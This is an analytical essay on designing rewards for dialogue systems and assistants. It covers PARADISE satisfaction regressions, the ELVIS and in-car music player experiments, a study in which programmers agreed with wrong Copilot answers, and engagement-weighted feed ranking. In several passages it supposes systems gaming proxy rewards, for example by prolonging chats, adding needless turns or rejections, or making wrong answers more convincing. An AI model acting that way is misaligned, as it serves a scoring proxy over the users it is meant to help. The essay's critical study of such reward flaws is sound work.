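One participant gave the agent 1 point when it was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 when it was only hungry, −0.35 when it was only thirsty and −1 when it was both. This ranks the four conditions sensibly, but an agent that stays by the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 at almost every step. Under this reward, its best policy is to stay there forever without eating.

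Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants rated the conditions one at a time, while only 30% mentioned how rewards would accumulate. Designers of chat assistants can easily overlook accumulation too. If every friendly reply earns a point, the assistant can earn more by prolonging the conversation.

Trial and error can also produce a reward that works only with the algorithm used to test it. Of the 22 participants whose rewards could be assessed for this, 15 had tried and rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them performed, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07.

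These results come from one toy problem, and an hour is not long. But the participants could check each attempt against a score that measured exactly what they were meant to achieve. Designers of interactive systems usually lack this advantage, since they can check a reward for user satisfaction only against other proxies.

### Hand-set weights in 2026

Researchers still choose weights by hand when they evaluate current language models. Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026), in *ToolTurns*, tested nine models as assistants that look things up with online tools. In each of 2,620 dialogues, a simulated user makes a vague request and then two follow-ups. A language model grades the dialogue from 0 to 1 on five aspects, and the overall score is

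0.30 × correctness + 0.20 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance + 0.20 × efficiency + 0.10 × adaptability

This is an evaluation score, and Gholami and colleagues don't train any model on it. They don't justify its weights. The score would act like a reward if a developer used it to choose between versions of an assistant.

The weights affect which model comes first. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, leads with 0.817, ahead of Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 4.8 with 0.809. Swapping the weights on efficiency and adaptability would put Opus ahead, by 0.839 to 0.827. Gholami and colleagues caution against reading much into gaps this small, but a developer who has to pick one model may still rely on them.

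A language model also judged separately whether each request was fully met. Opus succeeded on 69.6% of requests and GPT-5.4-mini on 56.3%, the second-lowest rate of the nine models. Across the models, the rankings by overall score and by success had a correlation of only 0.23. Efficiency accounts for more of the differences in overall score than any other aspect, even though correctness has a larger weight, because the models differ so much in how efficiently they use tools. GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest tool calls. It handled 28.3% of the opening requests without looking anything up, and succeeded on only 44.3% of those.

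In one dialogue, the user asks about the Samsung Galaxy S23, but the tool's list of phone brands is cut off at Lenovo. GPT-5.4-mini gives up on all three of the user's requests and scores 0.925. Opus tells the user that the database is unreliable, answers from its own knowledge and scores 0.60, although the judge counts all three requests as met. Gholami and colleagues don't say which model behaved correctly. If the aim is to give users what they asked for, adjusting the weights would hardly help, because Opus does better only on adaptability. With the other weights unchanged, the weight on adaptability would have to rise from 0.10 to more than 1.4 for Opus to score higher.

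## Fitting the weights to satisfaction surveys

A designer can ask some users how satisfied they were and calculate the weights that best reproduce their answers, instead of guessing how many turns a success is worth. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) set out a way to do this for spoken dialogue systems. The method was meant for comparing systems, but it produces a weighted sum that can score any dialogue, including those whose users never filled in a survey.

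Their example comes from a comparison of two telephone services for Italian train times. When a caller asks to go from Torino to Milano, Agent A repeats what it heard and waits for a yes or no. Agent B instead asks what time the caller wants to leave "from Merano to Milano" and relies on the caller to object. Danieli and Gerbino compared the two strategies in 1995 and found that Agent A completed more transactions, but its dialogues were about twice as long. They could not tell whether the difference in completion or the difference in length mattered more. The restaurant service that reads requests back to its callers posed the same problem, and the answer there depended on a penalty the designer had made up.

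### Turning a dialogue into numbers

The designer first lists the information that the caller and the system have to exchange, as a set of *attributes* with possible values. A simplified timetable task has four attributes: the departure city, the arrival city, morning or evening, and the departure time. The system has to learn the first three from the caller, and the caller the departure time from the system. The list doesn't depend on how the system asks its questions, so it works for both agents.

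Test users then call the system with a set task, such as finding an evening train from Torino to Milano, and complete a survey afterwards. The researchers wrote the task, so they know the correct value of every attribute and can compare it with the value at the end of the dialogue.

The share of correct values would make easy tasks look too successful. Someone who guesses between morning and evening will be right half the time. Walker and colleagues therefore measure success with the *kappa coefficient*, which corrects for chance:

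κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of values that are correct, and P(E) is the share that would be correct by chance. Kappa is 1 if every value is correct and 0 if the system does no better than chance. The estimate of P(E) is the sum of the squares of each value's share of the correct answers.

In a made-up set of 100 dialogues, Agent A gets the departure city right 78 times and the time of day 85 times. The agreement expected by chance, P(E), is 0.265 for the four cities and 0.5 for the two times of day. Kappa is 0.70 for both attributes, so A does equally well on them after correction for chance.

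Pooling all four attributes gives a kappa of 0.777 for Agent A and 0.555 for Agent B. Pooling lowers P(E) to 0.079, because the calculation allows for chance answers such as "evening" to a question about cities. As Walker and colleagues acknowledge, this inflates kappa if such mix-ups are rare, and averaging the kappas for each attribute is an alternative.

Kappa gives credit for partial success, but it treats all correct answers as equally good, so a slow train counts for as much as an express. Walker, Litman and colleagues add in their follow-up, *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE*, that their approach doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from no answer. The traveller to Leeds would have been better off with no answer, since they might then have checked the timetable.

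The designer also chooses some *costs*, which are quantities that should be kept low in a dialogue. These can include the number of utterances, the time taken, and the number of *repair utterances*, which correct a misunderstanding. In two sample dialogues, Agent A takes 23 utterances, 10 of them repairs, and Agent B takes 10, one of which counts as half a repair. In that utterance the caller both corrects the city and gives the time of day, so the researchers split it between the two attributes.

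### Calculating the weights

The performance of a dialogue is a weighted sum of its success and its costs:

Performance = αN(κ) − w₁N(c₁) − w₂N(c₂) − …

Each c is a cost, and α and the w's are the weights. N converts a measure to a *Z score*:

N(x) = (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x)

The standard deviation measures how widely values are spread around their mean. If dialogues average 38.6 utterances with a standard deviation of 18.9, a dialogue with 10 utterances has a Z score of −1.51, so it is about one and a half standard deviations shorter than average.

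Z scores put every measure on the same scale, whereas the terms in the 2016 chatbot's reward were on different scales. Without Z scores, recording time in minutes instead of seconds would make its weight 60 times larger.

*Multiple linear regression* then finds the weights that minimize the squared error between the sum and the users' satisfaction ratings. The researchers drop any measure that doesn't contribute significantly and refit the weights. They justify adding the terms by assuming that success and costs are additively independent, a condition from decision theory.

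### The timetable example

Walker and colleagues illustrate the calculation with hypothetical data for 16 users, eight for each agent. Satisfaction runs from 1 to 6.

| Average per dialogue | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Kappa | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Repair utterances | 27.0 | 10.1 |

A first regression on kappa, utterances and repairs finds that only kappa and repairs are significant. Fitting those two again gives

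Performance = 0.40N(κ) − 0.78N(repairs)

This equation explains 92% of the variance in satisfaction. Agent B has an average performance of 0.44 and Agent A has −0.44, even though A is more successful at the task. A's higher kappa adds about 0.10 to its score, but its extra repairs subtract about 0.54. With so few users, the difference between the agents is significant only at p < 0.07, which Walker and colleagues call a trend.

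The survey averages alone put B ahead, 3.5 to 2. The equation adds an estimate of how callers weigh success against repairs. In the original units, getting all four details right instead of two raises predicted satisfaction by about 1.1 points, roughly as much as avoiding ten repair utterances. Danieli and Gerbino would have needed such an estimate to choose between the agents.

This figure is hypothetical, like the data. Danieli and Gerbino found that Agent A produced fewer repair utterances than Agent B, but the invented table gives A nearly three times as many. B's better result therefore illustrates the calculation and isn't evidence that callers dislike being asked to confirm.

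The same weights can score part of a dialogue. In another invented example, Walker and colleagues compare how the two agents correct a misheard departure city. Agent A averages 6 repair utterances and scores −0.28 on this part, while Agent B averages 1.38 and scores 0.45. A designer could use such scores to choose the best strategy for each part of a conversation. But users rated whole dialogues, so scoring a part this way relies on the assumption that what pleases them overall also pleases them within each part. Walker and colleagues say that this assumption needs testing.

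Once the weights are known, the designer can score a new dialogue without a survey. The score still requires a measure of success, and kappa works only in trials, where callers have a set task.

### How to read a weight

The weight of 0.78 on repairs describes a pattern among the 16 dialogues. If two dialogues have the same kappa but one has about 12 more repairs (one standard deviation), the equation predicts that its user will be 0.78 standard deviations less satisfied, or about 1.4 points on the six-point scale.

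Because the unit is a standard deviation, the size of a weight depends on how much the signal varied in the trial. If every caller had been told the right train, success could not explain why some were more satisfied than others, and its weight would be zero however much callers cared about catching their trains.

Something like this may have happened in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (Hajdinjak and Mihelič, 2006), which tested a weather information service on 76 people and a revised version on 68. A hidden person did the listening so that the researchers could study how the service managed conversations without the effects of speech recognition errors. Kappa averaged 0.94 and 0.98 in the two tests, and it was a less significant predictor of satisfaction than usual. A designer who concluded from this that accuracy hardly mattered, and installed a poor speech recogniser to save money,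 would probably be making a mistake.

A weight also doesn't show what would happen if the designer changed the signal. Smeele and Waals (2003), in *Evaluation of a Speech-driven Telephone Information Service Using the PARADISE framework*, applied the method to a Dutch telephone line for flight information called Irene. Sixty-three employees of the research organisation TNO called it and rated it. The fitted equation was

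Satisfaction = 0.39N(task success) + 0.32N(user turns) − 0.33N(recognition errors)

Task success here means callers thought they had completed the task. The positive weight on user turns implies that callers were more satisfied when they had to speak more often, which is odd for a service that finds flights.

The failed calls suggest an explanation. Of the 21 calls in which Irene never provided flight information, 15 went wrong at the first question, about the departure city. A caller who gives up there takes fewer turns than one who gets through all the questions. The equation already includes task success, which should account for some of this, but a yes-or-no measure doesn't distinguish a caller who failed at once from one who nearly finished. Irene also offered to book another flight, and callers who liked the service may have been more willing to continue.

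Smeele and Waals conclude that improving the three factors can increase satisfaction. This is plausible for recognition errors and task success, but not for turns. If a designer used the equation as a reward, the system could raise its score by adding unnecessary turns, such as asking for the departure city twice.

Measuring the effect of a change requires making the change. In their follow-up, Walker and colleagues describe how they would test the weight on recognition accuracy. They would install a better speech recogniser, repeat the experiment with new users, and check whether performance rose by the predicted amount. They could not run the test because they didn't have a better recogniser.

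### Signals that rise and fall together

The number of utterances dropped out of the timetable equation partly because it has a correlation of 0.91 with the number of repairs. Every repair is also an utterance, and dialogues full of misunderstandings are long. Once the regression includes the number of repairs, the number of utterances adds little information about satisfaction.

It would be a mistake to conclude that callers don't mind long dialogues. In the same data, utterances on their own have a slightly stronger correlation with satisfaction (−0.91) than repairs do (−0.88). Replacing repairs with utterances and fitting the weights again gives

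Performance = 0.23N(κ) − 0.81N(utterances)

which still explains 87% of the variance. The two equations would make quite different rewards. A system penalised for repairs has a reason to avoid misunderstandings, while one penalised for utterances can also gain by leaving out useful information. With 16 dialogues, a difference of five percentage points is a weak reason for choosing one over the other.

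Keeping both signals would not solve the problem. Hajdinjak and Mihelič warn that when predictors are highly correlated, small errors in the data can change the weights a great deal. The regression can raise one weight and lower the other with almost no effect on its predictions. They recommend removing one of any two predictors whose correlation is above 0.7 or below −0.7, usually the less significant one. Correlations have to be checked in the data because the pairs aren't always obvious. In both of their experiments, the difference between the number of system and user turns had a correlation of 0.7 with the number of help messages.

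Removing a predictor makes the remaining weights more stable, but it doesn't show which signal users care about. To find that out, the designer needs dialogues in which the two signals don't follow their usual correlation, such as long conversations without misunderstandings. The designer can produce these in an experiment where one version of the system gives fuller answers.

Testing many candidate signals also makes false positives more likely. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 irrelevant signals will look significant by chance, and Hajdinjak and Mihelič considered 25 signals. Their final equations explained 58% of the variance in satisfaction in the first experiment and 26% in the second, up from 44% and 18% before they removed about 10% of the observations as outliers. The 92% in the timetable example is therefore a poor guide to what a designer should expect from real users.

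### Putting satisfaction on the same scale

Hajdinjak and Mihelič also point out that earlier work on PARADISE didn't mention that the satisfaction ratings, like the signals, have to be converted to Z scores. If the ratings aren't converted, they are on a different scale from the equation's output, and comparing the two produces large errors.

This criticism concerns the description more than the result. The timetable data give the published weights of 0.40 and 0.78 only if the satisfaction ratings are converted as well. With the raw ratings, the weights would be 0.74 and 1.43, but their ratio and the ranking of the agents would be the same.

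The scale does matter when predicting a rating. The predicted rating is the performance score times the standard deviation of satisfaction (1.84 in the example), plus the mean (2.75). One user of Agent B had a short, successful dialogue with a performance score of 1.43, which gives a predicted rating of 5.4. The user's actual rating was 6.

### Adding up the survey

The surveys used with PARADISE measure satisfaction with several questions. Users say whether the system was easy to understand, whether it understood them, whether the task was easy, whether the pace was right, whether they knew what they could say, how often the system was slow to reply, whether it worked as they expected, and whether they would use it regularly. Researchers score each answer from 1 to 5 and add up the scores, so satisfaction on these eight questions runs from 8 to 40.

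Hone and Graham (2000), in *Towards a tool for the Subjective Assessment of Speech System Interfaces (SASSI)*, object that adding up survey answers is meaningful only if all the questions measure the same thing. Otherwise, "one cannot simply add chalk to cheese". They also complain that researchers choose such questions by intuition and don't validate them. Larsen (2003), in *Assessment of spoken dialogue system usability*, likewise found that subjective measures, including those in PARADISE, are mostly ad hoc and rarely validated.

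To see how many qualities users were judging, Hone and Graham wrote a questionnaire of 50 statements and analysed 214 completed copies from people who had used one of eight speech systems. They looked for groups of statements that people tended to answer alike, and found six: accuracy, likeability, mental effort, annoyance, speed, and whether users knew what to say and what the system was doing. The six groups accounted for 64.7% of the variation in the answers. They conclude that attitudes to speech systems don't lie on a single scale.

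Their evidence doesn't rule out an overall sense of satisfaction behind the six groups. Their method constructs uncorrelated factors, so it can't show whether people who find a system accurate also tend to like it. They also tested their own questionnaire, not the PARADISE survey.

Smeele and Waals examined the PARADISE questions and found that they formed two groups. One covered how well the system understood the caller, how easy the task was, whether the system worked as expected, whether the caller would use it again, and an overall grade from 1 to 10, which Smeele and Waals had added. The other covered how easy the system's speech was to understand and whether callers knew what to say. The question about pace fitted neither group well. None of the logged signals significantly predicted the answers about pace or those in the second group, so including these answers in the total adds variation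 that the regression can't explain.

The choice of questions also affected the weights. With the overall grade included in the total, task success had a weight of 0.39, as in the equation above. Without it, task success was no longer significant, and the equation became

Satisfaction = 0.48N(user turns) − 0.51N(recognition errors)

The callers and their calls were the same, but a designer would have ended up with a reward that ignored whether people got their flight information. The total of the survey answers is itself a weighted sum, in which someone chose by judgement to give each question a weight of 1. Fitting the other weights to that total still depends on that judgement.

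The total can also make some relationships look more informative than they are. Hajdinjak and Mihelič note that speech recognition accuracy is often an exceptionally good predictor of satisfaction. But one of the survey questions asks whether the system understood the user, so the regression is partly predicting the user's own estimate of recognition accuracy.

Hajdinjak and Mihelič suggest adding up only the questions that concern the part of the system under study. To evaluate how their weather service managed conversations, they used four of the eight questions: whether it understood the user, how easy the task was, how quickly it responded, and whether it worked as expected. This raised the explained variance from 26% to 46% in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the first. However, they chose these questions partly because the logged signals could predict the answers.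 That choice partly explains the better fit, and the method may leave out things users care about that the log doesn't capture.

A designer could ask a single question about overall satisfaction, which Walker and colleagues allow, and so avoid adding up answers. Hone and Graham distrust single questions because people interpret the wording differently, and asking several questions on the same subject helps to even this out. They propose scoring each group of questions separately, then using regression to find how well each score predicts what people do later, such as choosing the speech system over an alternative. The weights on the questions would then come from evidence too. But this relies on behaviour to interpret the survey, and the designer used a survey because behaviour was hard to interpret.

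## Training on a fitted satisfaction function, and whether it transfers

A designer can use a fitted satisfaction function as the reward for a learning algorithm. Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, did this with ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the phone.

### The ELVIS experiment

ELVIS had to choose who would lead the conversation. Under system initiative, it asked for one piece of information at a time, with questions such as "Select by sender, subject or in order of arrival?" Under mixed initiative, it waited for the caller to say something like "Read me my messages from Kim." It also had three ways of summarising a folder, which differed in detail. If several messages matched a request, it could start reading the first one, list them all, or list them and tell the caller what to say next.

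The best choices weren't obvious. System initiative is tedious, but it limits what callers are likely to say, so the speech recogniser makes fewer mistakes.

For training, 73 people each called ELVIS three times. Each call involved two tasks, such as finding out when and where Kim's meeting was. ELVIS picked its strategies at random and kept to them for the rest of the call. After each of the 219 calls, the caller reported whether they had completed the task and filled in a satisfaction survey with totals from 8 to 40. Fitting these totals to the logged signals with the PARADISE method gave

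Performance = 0.27N(Comp) + 0.54N(MRS) − 0.09N(BargeIn%) + 0.15N(Rejection%)

N converts each measure to a Z score, as before. The equation explains 39% of the variance in satisfaction.

Comp is 1 if the caller believed they had completed the task and 0 otherwise. Walker could have checked the information that callers wrote down, but she used their belief because earlier results suggested that it predicted satisfaction better. ELVIS therefore gets full credit for completion when a caller writes down the wrong meeting room but believes it is right.

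MRS, the mean recognition score, measures how much of the caller's speech ELVIS recognized. "Read my messages from Kim" contains two concepts, so ELVIS scored 0.5 if it recognized only "read". BargeIn% is the rate at which callers interrupted, and Rejection% is the rate at which ELVIS said it hadn't understood. Neither the number of turns nor the length of the call contributed significantly.

To score a new call, someone still has to compare the recording with ELVIS's speech recognition output, and the caller has to report whether the task is complete. Walker hoped that automatic measures could eventually replace both.

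She had the survey totals for the training calls and could have used them directly as the reward, but she objected that satisfaction alone does not measure whether the system helped with the task. The fitted function only partly addresses this objection, because it counts task completion only to the extent that completing the task pleased callers.

### From scores to a policy

Each training call received a single reward, its performance score, at the end. The algorithm then had to work out how much each earlier choice was worth. It did this with *value iteration*, which works backwards from the end of the call:

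U(a, S) = Σ M(S, a, S′) × max U(a′, S′)

U(a, S) is the expected final score if ELVIS uses strategy a in state S and the best available strategies afterwards. M is the probability of moving to state S′, estimated from the training calls, and the sum runs over all possible next states.

Suppose after a system-initiative opening, 60% of callers ask to hear messages and 40% ask for a summary. If the best ways of continuing are worth 0.3 and 0.1 respectively, the opening is worth 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22. The algorithm recalculates every value this way, using its latest estimates for the next states, until the values barely change. ELVIS then uses the strategy with the highest value in each state.

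The software that ran ELVIS distinguished up to 110,592 states, and 219 calls were far too few to try every strategy in every state. For learning, Walker kept only four variables: whether ELVIS knew the caller's name, who was leading, how far the caller had got with the tasks, and whether they wanted to read or summarise. This left 18 states, which still allowed 1,062,882 policies. Using so few variables also limited what ELVIS could learn. For example, the states didn't record misunderstandings, so ELVIS couldn't learn to change strategy after several of them.

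The learned policy used system initiative and started reading the first matching message at once. It gave a detailed summary at the beginning of a call and shorter ones later. Outside an experiment, ELVIS couldn't detect how many tasks a caller had completed, so Walker tested a version that always gave the shorter summary.

### The test on six new callers

Six people who had never used ELVIS made 18 calls with the same tasks.

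| Average per call | Training, mixed initiative | Training, system initiative | All training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 25.0 | 28.9 | 27.5 | 31.7 |
| Callers who believed they had finished | 80% | 87% | 85% | 94% |
| User turns | 17.0 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 25.8 |
| Length in seconds | 296 | 339 | 312 | 369 |
| Recognition score | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Interruptions | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 7.8 |

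Satisfaction rose by 4.2 points, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.047), even though calls became longer.

A standard hand-written reward might well have trained ELVIS to do the opposite. The reward for the Cambridge restaurant service gave 20 points for success and subtracted 1 per turn. With these averages, mixed initiative would score 16 − 17 = −1.0 and system initiative 17.4 − 21.5 = −4.1, so mixed initiative would score higher even though callers liked it less. System initiative scores higher only if the penalty is below about 0.3 per turn. This supports fitting the weights instead of guessing them, but Walker didn't train a policy on any hand-written reward, so the experiment can't show how much better the fitted one was.

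She does argue that task completion alone would have been a poor reward, because callers could finish their tasks with any of ELVIS's strategies and the algorithm would have found no difference between them. But 87% of callers under system initiative believed they had finished, compared with 80% under mixed initiative. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size in a sample this small. Value iteration doesn't test for significance, though, so it would probably have picked system initiative, and there would have been little reason to trust that choice.

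It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. The training average includes the unpopular mixed-initiative calls, and system-initiative calls alone averaged 28.9, so a third of the gain could have come from comparing the two groups and dropping the worse one. The other 2.8 points may reflect better ways of reading and summarising messages, or the six people may have been easy to please. Walker acknowledges that a conventional experiment might have been feasible at this scale, and says her main aim was to find out whether the method could work.

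Satisfaction rose by roughly half a standard deviation, judging from the reported significance test, but the signals in the reward explain little of that rise. Believed completion rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which at a weight of 0.27 should raise satisfaction by about 0.07 standard deviations. Recognition didn't improve, rejections stayed at 5%, and interruptions, which the function penalises, doubled. Either the new policy improved something the function doesn't measure, or the new callers rated it more generously.

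The interruptions suggest that a signal's meaning can change when the policy changes. In the training calls, callers who interrupted more were slightly less satisfied. But the learned policy starts reading the first matching message without asking, and callers can interrupt to quickly skip a message they don't want. Walker thinks reading without asking works partly because interrupting takes so little effort. If so, further training on the same function could discourage a strategy that suits callers well.

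The positive weight on rejections is also risky. Rejections went with higher satisfaction once the recognition score was taken into account, perhaps because callers would rather hear that ELVIS didn't understand than have it act on a misheard request. But when used as a reward function, the weight rewards unnecessary rejections too. ELVIS couldn't learn to reject more often because its rule for rejecting speech was fixed. A system that could change the rule might get a higher reward by asking people to repeat things it had heard correctly, unless the extra rejections lowered its recognition score enough to cancel the gain.

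### A music player for drivers

ELVIS was a working system before it learned anything, but Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, wanted to train a music player for cars before a working version existed. The player had to decide when to stop asking questions and present the songs it had found, and whether to read them out or show them on a screen.

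To collect data, six people secretly played the part of the system while 21 users searched for music, some of the time in a driving simulator. The users rated each task afterwards. A regression on their ratings gave

Task ease = −20.2 × turns + 11.8 × task completion + 8.7 × presentation score

Task ease is the average of users' ratings of how easy the task was and whether they had trouble finding information. The equation explained only 14% of the variance in task ease.

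The presentation score comes from four more survey questions, so a system can't observe it while training. Rieser and Lemon fitted curves that estimate it from the number of songs presented. The estimated score for a spoken list falls with each extra song and is negative for four or more songs. For a list on the screen, it peaks at about 15 songs.

They then built a simulated user from the same recordings and trained the player on about 20,000 dialogues with it. Simulation let the player try strategies that none of the six human operators had used.

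Seventeen people tested the result against a system that imitated the average operator. They completed 204 dialogues, typing their requests so that speech recognition errors wouldn't affect the ratings.

| Average | Imitating the operators | Trained on the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Task ease | 4.78 | 5.51 |
| Would use it in future | 3.86 | 4.68 |
| Turns | 5.86 | 5.07 |
| Songs shown on screen | 52.2 | 8.7 |
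| Reward | −628 | 38 |

All these differences were statistically significant. This is better evidence than the ELVIS test because the same people used both systems, so a more generous group of users can't explain the improvement.

But Rieser and Lemon didn't compare the fitted reward with a hand-written one either, and the operators were easy to beat because they often showed too many songs or waited too long before showing any. One responded to a request for "Layla" by putting all 142 versions on the screen. A designer could have fixed part of this with a rule against long lists.

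A reward can be useful without predicting each person's rating accurately, as long as it ranks the available choices correctly on average. This equation explained only 14% of the variance, so its typical error is only about 7% smaller than the error from predicting the average rating every time. But rewarding fewer questions and fewer songs was apparently enough to train a player that improved on the operators.

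The size of the reward means much less. The curve for lists on the screen is a parabola, which falls ever faster beyond its peak. In one simulated dialogue, showing more than a hundred songs produced a presentation score of about −2,150, although the original users had rated their tasks on a five-point scale. Such lists help explain why the average reward rose from −628 to 38 while rated task ease rose by only 15%. (The paper's conclusion gives the rise as 49%, which doesn't match its own averages.) The exaggerated penalty did little harm here because long lists were bad anyway. If users had sometimes needed one, the penalty would have outweighed everything else in the reward.

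### Reusing a fitted function

A designer might want to use a fitted function for new users, an improved version of the system or a different service altogether.

Walker tested her function on unseen ELVIS calls. She fitted the weights on 90% of the training calls, predicted satisfaction in the remaining 10%, and repeated this ten times. On average, the equation explained 37% of the variance in the calls used for fitting and 38% in the held-out calls. This is good evidence that the weights weren't tailored to particular calls. But each person had called three times, so most of the held-out calls came from people whose other calls she had used to fit the weights. The held-out calls also involved the same system and tasks.

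Walker included rates such as interruptions per utterance to make the function more useful elsewhere, because raw counts depend on how long a task takes. She says a separate study with Kamm and Litman provides some evidence that the function may generalise to other systems. Rieser and Lemon cite the same study but consider it unclear how well such functions transfer to other systems and user groups.

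Experience with the system could also change the weights. All of the ELVIS callers were new to it, and Walker expects that regular users might come to prefer different strategies. Being told what to say helps new callers but may irritate them once they know the system.

Rieser and Lemon checked their own reward by fitting the equation again to ratings from the final test.

| Data | Turns | Task completion | Presentation score | Variance explained |
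|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human operators | −0.20 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 12% |
| System imitating them | −0.34 | – | 0.54 | 55% |
| Trained system | −0.36 | – | 0.49 | 48% |

The equations for the two automatic systems are nearly identical, and each predicted ratings of the other system about as well as ratings of its own. This is a fairly easy test, since the same 17 people used both systems for similar tasks.

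Only the equation from the human operators had served as a reward, and it was less similar to the others. Task completion dropped out of the later equations because almost everyone completed their tasks. The weight on presentation roughly tripled relative to the weight on turns. Rieser and Lemon call the function relatively stable, which is true of the signs of its weights but not of their sizes.

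Training also moved the player into a range where the function was less accurate. Most dialogues with the human operators took more than 14 turns, and the function predicted ratings poorly for much shorter ones. The trained player averaged about five turns. Optimisation tends to produce dialogues that differ from those used to fit the function.

Hajdinjak and Mihelič found even less stability between the two tests of their weather service. A hidden person managed the conversations in the first test, and software did so in the second. When they fitted the answers to the four survey questions about conversation management, the first test gave

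Performance = −0.61N(no data) − 0.16N(alternatives) + 0.21N(task completion)

and the second gave

Performance = −0.35N(checks) + 0.35N(κ) + 0.35N(answers) − 0.17N(abandoned requests)

"No data" is the number of times the service said it didn't have the requested forecast, and "alternatives" is the number of times it directed the user to information it did have. "Checks", "answers" and "abandoned requests" are rates, not counts. The equations have no signals in common.

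A designer who used the first equation as a reward would mainly be penalising the service for telling users that it didn't have a forecast. In the second test, these messages were not significantly related to satisfaction. Hajdinjak and Mihelič think the new software guided users to available forecasts flexibly enough that a missing one no longer bothered them. If so, improving a system can make a reward fitted to its earlier version out of date.

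The two equations may exaggerate the change, however, because a regression can easily swap one highly correlated signal for another. In the first test, the rates at which the service gave information and reported having none had a correlation of −0.8, so the two signals were largely redundant. Hajdinjak and Mihelič don't report how well the first equation would have predicted satisfaction in the second test, which would have been a more direct check.

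Anyone who reuses an equation also has to keep the means and standard deviations used to compute its Z scores. If the designer recalculates them for each system, every system will have an average score of zero, however satisfied its users are.

### Programmers who agreed with wrong answers

A function that predicts satisfaction well can still be a bad reward if users are satisfied with wrong answers. Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, with programmers using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant based on a large language model. An NFR, or non-functional requirement, is a condition such as "the system shall ensure the integrity of health records" that applies to a whole program and has no simple test.

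They hired 49 programmers to check a medical records program against requirements from HIPAA, the American health privacy law. For each requirement, the programmer asked Copilot how far the program met it, why, and where the relevant code was, then rated their agreement with each part of the answer from 1 to 4. Two experts had independently worked out the correct answers and settled their disagreements by discussion.

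| Part of the answer | Average agreement (out of 4) | Match with the experts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| How far the program meets the requirement | 3.27 | 0.381 |
| Reasoning | 3.31 | 0.520 |
| Location of the code | 3.34 | 0.203 |

Programmers agreed with 91% to 94% of the answers. One requirement was that the program implement procedures for creating passwords. Copilot cited a file that resets passwords, and the programmer strongly agreed.

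F1 combines *precision*, the share of Copilot's answers that were correct, and *recall*, the share of correct answers that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For locating code, Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues report a precision of 0.151, a recall of 0.142 and an F1 of 0.203. That precision and recall would give an F1 of 0.146, and F1 can't exceed both numbers if all three are averages over the same requirements. There may be an error, or they may have averaged the numbers differently, but accuracy is very low either way. The 0.520 for reasoning isn't comparable because it measures how similar Copilot's explanation was to the experts' text, so a correct explanation in different words could lose points.

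After removing low-quality responses, they applied PARADISE to 32 dialogues and obtained

Satisfaction = −0.583N(words per response) − 0.485N(given data) + 0.422N(proactive turns)

"Given data" is the number of turns in which Copilot provided information, and a proactive turn is one in which it took the initiative. The equation doesn't include measured task success. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues conclude that correctness didn't drive satisfaction.

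The data are too limited for such a firm conclusion. The regression started with 21 candidate predictors, which together explained 73% of the variance. With only 32 dialogues, 21 columns of random numbers would explain about 68% on average. Task success was the last predictor removed, at p = 0.134, and a moderate effect could easily miss the threshold in a sample this small. It's also unclear what task success measured. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues describe it as kappa, which can't exceed 1, but list values up to 1.80.

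The three remaining weights are uncertain too. One dialogue contained 12 of the 36 proactive turns, so the apparent benefit of taking the initiative may depend heavily on one person. The number of turns that gave information correlated at 0.98 with the total number of turns. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues advise assistants not to dump information on users, but the equation could equally mean that people disliked long conversations, or that hard requirements took longer and annoyed them more.

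They also warn developers not to optimise an assistant against this function, because they expect that to make wrong answers more convincing without making the assistant more accurate. The warning holds even if the weights are wrong, because nothing in the function rewards correct answers. An assistant could raise its score by being brief and taking the initiative while remaining just as inaccurate.

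Adding ELVIS's measure of task completion would not fix this, since the programmer who strongly agreed with the answer about passwords would presumably also have reported the task as complete. The designer needs someone to check the answers, as the two experts did. The designer would probably also have to set the weight on correctness by judgement, because a regression on satisfaction will give it little weight if users can't tell which answers are correct.

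## Weighted sums of predicted engagement in feeds

A social media feed has to score posts before the user sees them, whereas PARADISE scores a dialogue after it ends. People write about 400 million posts a day on X, formerly Twitter, and each user reads only a few hundred of them, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The platform therefore has to predict which posts a user will respond to.

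For each candidate post, a machine learning model estimates the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The feed multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the products and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top:

score = w₁P(like) + w₂P(reply) + w₃P(share) + …

Milli and colleagues cite leaked documents in which TikTok's formula is also a weighted sum of predicted engagement. Its terms cover likes, comments, whether the user plays the video, and expected watch time.

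In reinforcement learning terms, the score is the expected reward for showing the post. If the platform counts a like as 0.5 and a reply as 5, the score is the average number of points the post will produce. This holds even if people who reply to a post also tend to like it, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. Ranking posts this way amounts to setting the discount factor to 0, so anything that happens later, such as a return visit next week, doesn't count unless the model predicts that too.

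### The published weights

Suppose post A is a photograph of a sunset, with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply. Post B is a complaint about train fares, with a 3% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. If a like is worth 0.5 and a reply is worth w, the scores are

A: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.005w = 0.05 + 0.005w

B: 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.02w = 0.015 + 0.02w

B overtakes A once w is more than about 2.33.

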